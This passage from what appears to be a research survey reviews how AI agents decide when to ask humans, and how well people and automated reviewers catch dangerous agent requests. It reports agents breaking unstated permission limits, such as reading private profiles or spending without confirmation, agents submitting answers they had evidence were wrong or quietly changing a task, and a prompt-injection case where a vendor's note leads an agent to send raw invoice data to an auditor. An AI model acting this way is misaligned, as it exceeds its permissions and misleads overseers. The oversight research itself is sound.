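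Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on completed tasks instead of correct choices. Their robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The robot also looks up recordings of experts doing similar tasks. In one example, an earlier system found the right recordings for putting a bowl on a cabinet but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet. The new system adds a predictor trained to estimate how far the model's next movement will be from an expert's. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help.

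To set the threshold, the researchers run whole tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. A threshold passes only if so few failures would be unlikely for a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit. For example, with a 15% limit, 100 trial tasks, 10 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of wrongly passing any of them, a threshold passes only if 6 or fewer tasks fail. The robot then uses the passing threshold that led to the fewest requests for help. The failure count includes errors in perception and movement, which KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover. It would also include the helper's mistakes if the same kind of helper took part in the calibration.

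Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, the system raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the earlier one and met its target in most settings. The expert supplied the next movement instead of choosing from a menu, and so did part of the execution that a multiple-choice question would leave to the robot. Calibrating the system by testing 10 thresholds on 100 tasks also takes 1,000 runs with an expert on call, which is practical in a simulator but would take weeks on a physical robot.

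## Tests of whether language-model agents know when to ask

Most of the robots in those experiments choose among a few possible next steps, so they can use a threshold to decide whether to ask. An agent that repairs a program or answers questions from a database has no short list of options. It reads files, runs commands and writes code over many steps, and any step can reveal that it lacks a fact it needs. The agent may fail to notice the gap, notice it and guess, or ask a question whose answer doesn't help. A rule for asking based on confidence doesn't help if the agent hasn't noticed the gap.

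### Tasks that require questions

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks that an agent can rarely pass without asking for help. Half are software repairs and half are questions to answer from a database. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, started with tasks that leading models could already do and had annotators add three to five *blockers* to each. A blocker is a gap or conflict in the instructions that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing.

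In 42% of the blockers, a necessary fact is missing. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictory, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south. The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the missing information.

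Many blockers appear only after work begins. In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database questions but couldn't look inside the database, and the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the blockers.

The agent asks a question by calling a tool that stands in for a human colleague. A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the question with a list of prepared ones. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the prepared answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool rejects very broad questions and resolves at most one blocker at a time. When the researchers checked the second model's decisions against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

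The benchmark's main score for the questions is *Ask-F1*, which combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of blockers the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks four questions. Three are relevant, but two concern the same blocker, so the agent resolves only two blockers. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50 and Ask-F1 is 0.60. An agent that resolved four of five blockers by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.08, and an Ask-F1 of about 0.15.

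The agent with a score of 0.60 would still fail the task, since a correct solution requires resolving every blocker. Ask-F1 also gives a missed blocker the same weight whether it concerns a label on a chart or the deletion of a customer's records. Under the basic inequality for when to ask, these two cases would count very differently because the losses differ.

### Results with and without the missing information

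All the models ran in the same *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions mentioned a knowledgeable human collaborator and told the agent to ask about anything it couldn't resolve itself. In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

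| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed with the asking tool | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% |
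| Software, GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 1.5 | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 1.8 | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 4.7 | 26% | 35% | 30% |

The pass rates are lower than the quality of the questions suggests because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would resolve all four at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

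Pass rates also don't measure how much work an agent makes for its overseer. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed about 20% of all tasks, but only 23% of GLM's questions were relevant, compared with 39% of Gemini's.

### Overlooked gaps, guesses and useless questions

The two GPT models mostly failed to notice gaps. They asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four blockers. When a user asked GPT-5.4 to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badges, apparently without realising that it had changed the task. Scale Labs suggests that such failures are more common in software repair because models know many standard engineering solutions and fill gaps with them, whereas a database question about an undefined business term more obviously requires asking someone.

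Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and carried on. Trinh and colleagues used another language model to classify the failed attempts. In 20 of the database failures, Claude had the asking tool but pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In 8 of those 20, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Without the tool, it did this in 9 of 20, so being able to ask made little difference. These samples are small, but they show why a test that only checks whether a model can detect ambiguity may overstate how often it will ask.

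Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on the database tasks, and about four of its 6.6 questions per task were irrelevant. Part of the difficulty is working out which fact is missing. In the logic problems in Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models that needed two or more missing facts rarely identified all of them, even when the researchers told them how many were missing. The models did better when they read the answer to each question before asking the next than when they sent the same number of questions at once, but asking one at a time interrupts an overseer several times instead of once.

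Useless questions can also harm the work itself. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions and a simulated user. Extra questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information, which offset the benefit of anything useful the agent learned from them.

### Unclear permissions

The blockers in HiL-Bench mostly concern what the user wants. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when an agent doesn't know what it is allowed to do. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The constraints included which files the agent could open and which actions required approval. Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) ran in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

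With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 99%. When the goal was missing, they finished the task in only 14% of runs, so a user would at least see that something had gone wrong. When the constraints were missing, they still finished the task in 78% of runs but obeyed the constraints in only 5%, and no run did both.

The test's design partly explains that last result, since nobody had told the agents the rules they broke. The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions presented private profiles as a resource for the job. An agent that noticed the conflict could have asked for permission. Across the ambiguous versions, the agents finished 72% of runs and broke the constraints in more than half.

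Agents asked a question in about 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody replied, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about those. The estimate generously assumes that one reply would supply everything missing.

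The agents asked least about the gaps that lead to overreach, and those gaps didn't stop them from finishing the task. This is the most worrying of the benchmark results for an overseer who relies on permission requests.

### Escalating when the chance of error is known

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied the decision to escalate separately from noticing a gap. They used records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. For each case, a model predicted the human decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers usually gave the model a hint about how reliable the prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700.

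Every model escalated less often when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but the models differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. The researchers defined each model's threshold as the estimated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 75%. The last column, calculated from the formula for the best threshold, shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for each model's threshold to be right.

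| Model | Threshold | Distance from 75%, in points | An error would have to cost this many escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | More than +25 | No ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | More than +25 | No ratio fits |

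The researchers hadn't stated any costs at this point, so a threshold of 92% isn't a mistake in itself. It would suit a bank that loses a lot from each bad loan. But a designer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much bolder agent without having asked for one. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy when they had no hint. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimates for groups of cases ranged from 38 percentage points too low, for some loans, to 27 points too high, for some comments, so a single correction to the threshold could not fix the errors.

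The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62% of cases without this information and 64% with it. Longer reasoning made no difference alone, but combined with the stated cost it raised the figure to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the stated cost, and to 87% with longer reasoning as well. A designer can therefore change a model's threshold for escalating with a prompt, but even at its best GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly in about one case in eight.

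### Training agents to ask

Training moved the threshold further. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including tests with reworded costs and tests on film recommendations, which the training had left out.

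Without the hints, the model's accuracy fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where such errors matter most, it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The model had therefore learned to apply an asking rule to a given probability, a skill that transferred well, but it hadn't learned to tell when it was likely to be wrong, which is the harder part of deciding whether to ask.

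Trinh and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3 32B, for that harder part using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. The reward did not depend on whether the final solution worked.

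After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, resolved more blockers, and passed more often on 30 new tasks of the same type. A model trained only on database questions also improved on software repairs, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

That is good evidence that training can teach the skill and some evidence that it transfers. But the two types of task shared the same asking tool, the same three kinds of blocker and the same judge of what counted as relevant, so the model may have learned partly how this benchmark hides information. Kovalenko and Redchych's results are a reason for caution, because training made their small office agents more likely to spend money without confirmation when the tools were unfamiliar. Neither training study tested whether a model that had learned to request facts would also request permission.

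The reward also implicitly sets how much of the overseer's time an agent should use to find a blocker. In a task with four blockers, finding one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. Asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker, so an agent could ask six questions to get one useful answer and still gain reward. If the overseer is busy, the designer would need a larger penalty.

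### Newer models and stronger instructions

The best models no longer score as low as they did in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24% of all HiL-Bench tasks with the asking tool, and GPT-5.5 later passed 29%. By early October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, each with a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. If these scores are still the percentages of tasks passed in three attempts, as on the earlier leaderboard, the best model with the asking tool now does about as well as early-2026 models did with full information.

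Scale Labs gives no reason for the rise. The models may have become better at noticing gaps, or their developers may have trained them on similar tasks, since 200 of the test's 300 tasks are public. Scale Labs lists a model only if its developer is encountering the prompts for the first time. This rule limits direct copying, but developers could still train their models on similar tasks. Either way, language models can probably learn when to ask.

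A model's score in one harness is a poor guide to how often it will ask in another. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on HiL-Bench tasks, using each product's default settings. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. Some products strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work.

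The researchers then added a new asking tool and much firmer instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. Codex asked 4.7 questions on average, up from 0.5, and passed 53% of the tasks. Claude Code passed only 15%. It responded more when the researchers stopped it from treating hints in the existing code as answers, but that change didn't help Codex. Instructions that helped one product sometimes made another worse.

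Tests that tell the agent to ask don't measure whether it would ask unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026), for instance, makes coding problems vague by omitting details, removing constraints or substituting imprecise terms, and its prompt instructs the agent to ask about anything ambiguous. A good result is evidence that the agent can spot ambiguity when it is told to look for it.

### What simulated overseers leave out

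The HiL-Bench tool replies instantly, however many questions an agent asks. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but it doesn't account for an overseer who stops reading questions carefully after being asked too many. The tool also returns only prepared facts. A real colleague might say that either option is fine, that she doesn't know, or that the task is no longer needed, or she might confidently give a wrong answer. The benchmark excludes all of these replies because each blocker has exactly one correct resolution.

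An instant reply also means the agent never has to decide what to do while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. In their example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

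An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. A question that the agent could have answered from the records may hold up one that only the person can answer, so no agent can tell on its own what effect its question will have. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. But the simulated person always answers correctly, and is as likely to respond to the tenth question as to the first.

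## Experiments on people who answer permission requests

Unlike these simulated overseers, people make mistakes and get tired of questions. Two studies from August 2026 measured how often people refuse actions that an agent should not take. People refused 14% of these actions in one study and 60% in the other.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

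Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, so the whole table can be filled in.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
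| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column of numbers matters to a designer who wants a person to check whatever the automated reviewer lets through. Testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the ones it missed were also harder for people to catch. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The benefit could be larger in practice, because people who saw only a few doubtful commands might pay more attention than these testers did.

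Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among people supervising an agent. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command was placed at random, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

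Anthropic sells the reviewer and published these results in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless ones that the testers and the reviewer refused. Without that number, the 89% is hard to judge, because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. They worked in an environment built for the study, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do serious damage there. An engineer protecting her own project might read more carefully, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often she would refuse. Still, six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command, and the lack of real stakes probably doesn't explain every approval.

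### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan preregistered the main hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data.

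One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and escalating ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining group first wrote rules telling the assistant whether to go ahead automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

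| Arrangement | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with escalation | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as permission requests, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first". Choosing "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but participants could not have known that when they wrote the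 rule.

People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the automated-review group. Some of that difference comes from who got the requests, since participants who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it. But this can't explain the difference in the table, which counts every overreach action for every participant. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful. Yan did not test this or any other explanation.

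After correction for multiple comparisons, the 20-point gap between writing rules and approving every action was still statistically significant, but the gap of about 14 points between writing rules and automated review was not. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited 19 more for the rules group alone. Without these later recruits, the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points, so the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result. The more serious limits are that the day was simulated, nobody's money or messages were at risk, and the four categories were broad.

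Yan's figures also partly reflect what people wanted. An action counted as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the participant welcomed it. More than 80% of each group that received the request agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have wanted it to. Likewise, someone who agreed to buy $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, so their approval doesn't show that they overlooked the purchase.

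Other approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. Before the session, Yan asked them about examples similar to the overreach actions. In the rules group, 56 later requests matched an example that the participant had answered with "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have approved the requests without considering them.

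### Why the results differ so much

The studies differ in many ways at once, so comparing their results can't show which differences matter. The table lists the main ones.

| Difference | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants | Evidence that it affects refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common bad requests were | One per session | 7 of 18 actions | Conjecture |
| Wording | Computer commands | Plain descriptions | Partly tested in other experiments |
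| Expertise | Professional testers | No software background | Conjecture |
| Stakes | A test environment | A simulated personal account | Conjecture |
| Session length | Sometimes more than 50 requests | At most 18 requests | Refusals fell during Anthropic's sessions |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising the assistant | Conjecture |

Session length can explain only a little of the gap between the studies. Anthropic's testers refused just 17% of dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few requests. If they had refused at that rate throughout, the gap would have been about 43 percentage points instead of 46.

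The rarity of bad requests is a more plausible cause. An overseer deciding whether to check a request carefully faces the same trade-off as a system deciding whether to ask. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and always catches a bad request, and a bad action takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves time only if more than 1 request in 180 is bad. An overseer who has just approved 50 harmless commands could reasonably guess that bad requests are rarer than that.

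Nobody has tested this explanation by giving people the same permission requests and varying how many are bad. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, offers an informal comparison. It analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them, so people don't always do as badly with raw commands as Anthropic's testers did. But the players knew they were looking for threats and scored points for finding them, so the game differed from Anthropic's test in more than how rare the threats were.

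The professional testers refused far less often than the people with no software background. If expertise explains the difference, it must have reduced refusals, which is unexpected. Perhaps familiarity with commands makes people quicker to approve them. Neither group had anything at stake, but people may have found it easier to imagine an assistant reading their own messages than to worry about a test environment.

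It may also matter whether participants see answering requests as their main task. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study, so permission requests probably felt like interruptions.

Until someone separates these causes, designers have no reliable error rate to use in a rule for when to ask. For example, the robot's action in the off-switch game might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the overseer approves 86% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, asking her is worth about −0.9 even if she never blocks a good one, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If she approves 94% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, like Yan's participants who ruled on every action, asking is worth about 2.4.

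### Repeated warnings and alerts

Researchers have studied how people respond to repeated security warnings and clinical alerts for much longer than they have studied permission requests. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning was weaker the second time they saw it and kept falling with each repetition. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar warnings elsewhere, but their attention recovers after a period without warnings. If permission requests work the same way, a break could restore some of an overseer's attention, while trivial requests from one agent could make her less careful with requests from another.

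Clinical software interrupts doctors and nurses to warn them about drug interactions or remind them about care that a patient is due. A clinician who dismisses an alert is in a similar position to an overseer who approves a command, because each response is the quickest way to get back to work.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 clinicians to compare two explanations for ignored alerts. The first is *cognitive overload*, in which people receive too many alerts at once to pick out the useful ones. The second is *desensitization*, in which people respond less and less to a particular alert as they get used to it. The remedy for overload is to remove useless alerts, while the remedy for desensitization is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

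The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of new reminders didn't decline steadily over the following months. Clinicians' overall workload, measured by visits and patients, made no clear difference.

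These are associations in past records, and the results of other studies conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitization. They also cite work that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may do so because the alert is a duplicate or the patient is a known exception. Similarly, a high approval rate doesn't prove that an overseer is inattentive if nearly all the requests are harmless. Planting a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, is a much better test of attention.

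Showing fewer alerts can work just as well. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes a randomised trial of a revised flu vaccination alert at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Revising the text alone barely changed how often the alert appeared. The hospital then removed the button for dismissing the alert and stopped showing it in procedure areas. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and vaccination orders did not fall. The evidence for more complex remedies is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes ranking alerts by severity and using machine learning to suppress some of them, but the supporting studies each covered a single site.

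Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests may not help much. Automated review cut them from 18 to 10 per person by removing only requests for useful actions, yet participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% when they ruled on everything. The difference is smaller than the margins of error on Yan's other comparisons, so it may be due to chance, and 18 short requests may not be enough to tire anyone. But Anthropic's testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Fewer requests would not have helped much if those testers didn't understand the commands or weren't looking for danger.

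### Showing what an action will do

Sometimes a request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw data.

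The researchers tested four ways of presenting permission requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
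| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the volunteers read in the statement of the consequence that the attachment contained raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. They weren't told that this was a violation, so they had to compare it with their instructions.

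Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain because the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study also wasn't preregistered. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

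Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and people behave exactly as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the stated consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more harmless ones and add nearly five hours of reading. When unsafe requests are this rare, a designer would do better to use the fuller version for a small number of risky actions than for every command. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may pay less attention when violations are rare, and they ask for studies that vary the rate.

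The browser game gives some idea of how people handle commands whose effects are hidden. Players approved only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed this just above the request. Players also refused a command that only cleared old build files in 45% of cases, probably because it began with the same letters as a command that can wipe a disk. These errors also occur outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which permission requests showed a command instead of its effects on the user's files.

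Older findings on wording are mixed. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) reviewed 97 papers in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* and found that users trust messages with technical details but struggle with the jargon. They recommend giving people advice they can act on. They also describe a phishing experiment in which how severe people thought the consequences would be did not predict their behavior. Stating a consequence may therefore work better when it helps people understand an action than when it only alarms them.

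Redesigning an alert can have a large effect on how people respond to it. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial of two alerts that encouraged clinicians to prescribe beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. Clinicians dismissed the commercial version outright more than 70% of the time and never prescribed the drug after seeing it. They dismissed the redesigned version 38% of the time and prescribed the drug after 14% of the alerts. The trial compared two complete designs, so the wording may account for only part of the difference.

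Designers can't rely on users' impressions to find out whether a permission request works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked code written by agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks, but they felt about equally confident on all of them. Yan's participants also reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

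### The missing experiment

In all these experiments, researchers ask people about individual actions or vary how much people see. None compares a group shown risks as single actions with a group shown the same risks as high-level choices, so the experiments can't show whether a few broader questions would protect people better.

Researchers could base such an experiment on Yan's simulated day. While planning a trip budget, the agent could ask one group for permission to read recent bank transactions, as one request among many. It could ask another group whether to base the budget on the trip confirmations alone or on the bank transactions as well. Both groups would need the same facts about what the agent would read and why. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly repeat Hossain and colleagues' test of added information.

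The high-level version might do better because it offers a safer way to finish the task, or worse if it hides risks. Someone who approves a six-step plan for a trip could overlook a lounge pass in step five, and a problem that appears halfway through the work would not be in the plan. Researchers would therefore have to count harm from actions that no question mentioned, as well as harm from bad answers.

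*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes fairly close to testing the effect of a question's level. Its participants could edit an agent's plan before the agent started and take part in each step as the agent carried it out. But editing a plan and supervising its steps are different jobs, so the study doesn't isolate that effect. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

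A realistic version would need many participants, because each person should see only one or two dangerous requests. With one per person, an experiment would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 24%. The experiment could also vary the number of requests each person reviews, since there is little evidence on how workload affects reliability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as questions accumulate, and names a study of human reviewers as the next step.

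The agent should also be able to keep working after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. If a user refuses one command to read a bank statement, the agent can still look for the same information elsewhere. Choosing a budget based only on trip confirmations would stop the agent from getting the bank data by any means, provided it interprets the answer that way.

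## Records of driverless cars that ask remote assistants

Driverless cars on public roads send bounded queries to trained, paid overseers, and a wrong or late answer can hurt someone. The companies call these overseers *remote assistants* to distinguish them from remote drivers, who would steer and brake from a distance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants at Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers about things like unusual road closures. Most of the published detail is about Waymo.

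### How a Waymo car asks

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of remote assistants, and software matches the request with a free assistant who is certified for that type of question. The assistants don't watch particular cars. Waymo wrote in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that a car may send a request even if it could confidently proceed, so the rule for sending requests isn't simply a confidence threshold.

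The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether anyone is in the car or whether the interior is clean. On the road, the assistant can answer questions like the one about traffic cones and, according to Waymo, can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it. Proposing a path is closer to the details of driving than choosing a lane, which is a high-level choice.

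The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer, so it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone responds. It can also reject or delay the advice it receives. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. If the car decides that stopping is safest, it stops, and Waymo may have to send someone to retrieve it.

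Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That month, the median one-way delay between car and assistant was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

These delays cover only the time taken to transmit data. Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to advice, including the time the assistant takes to look and reply, was "a matter of seconds". He had also asked for the worst-case time, but Waymo did not give it.

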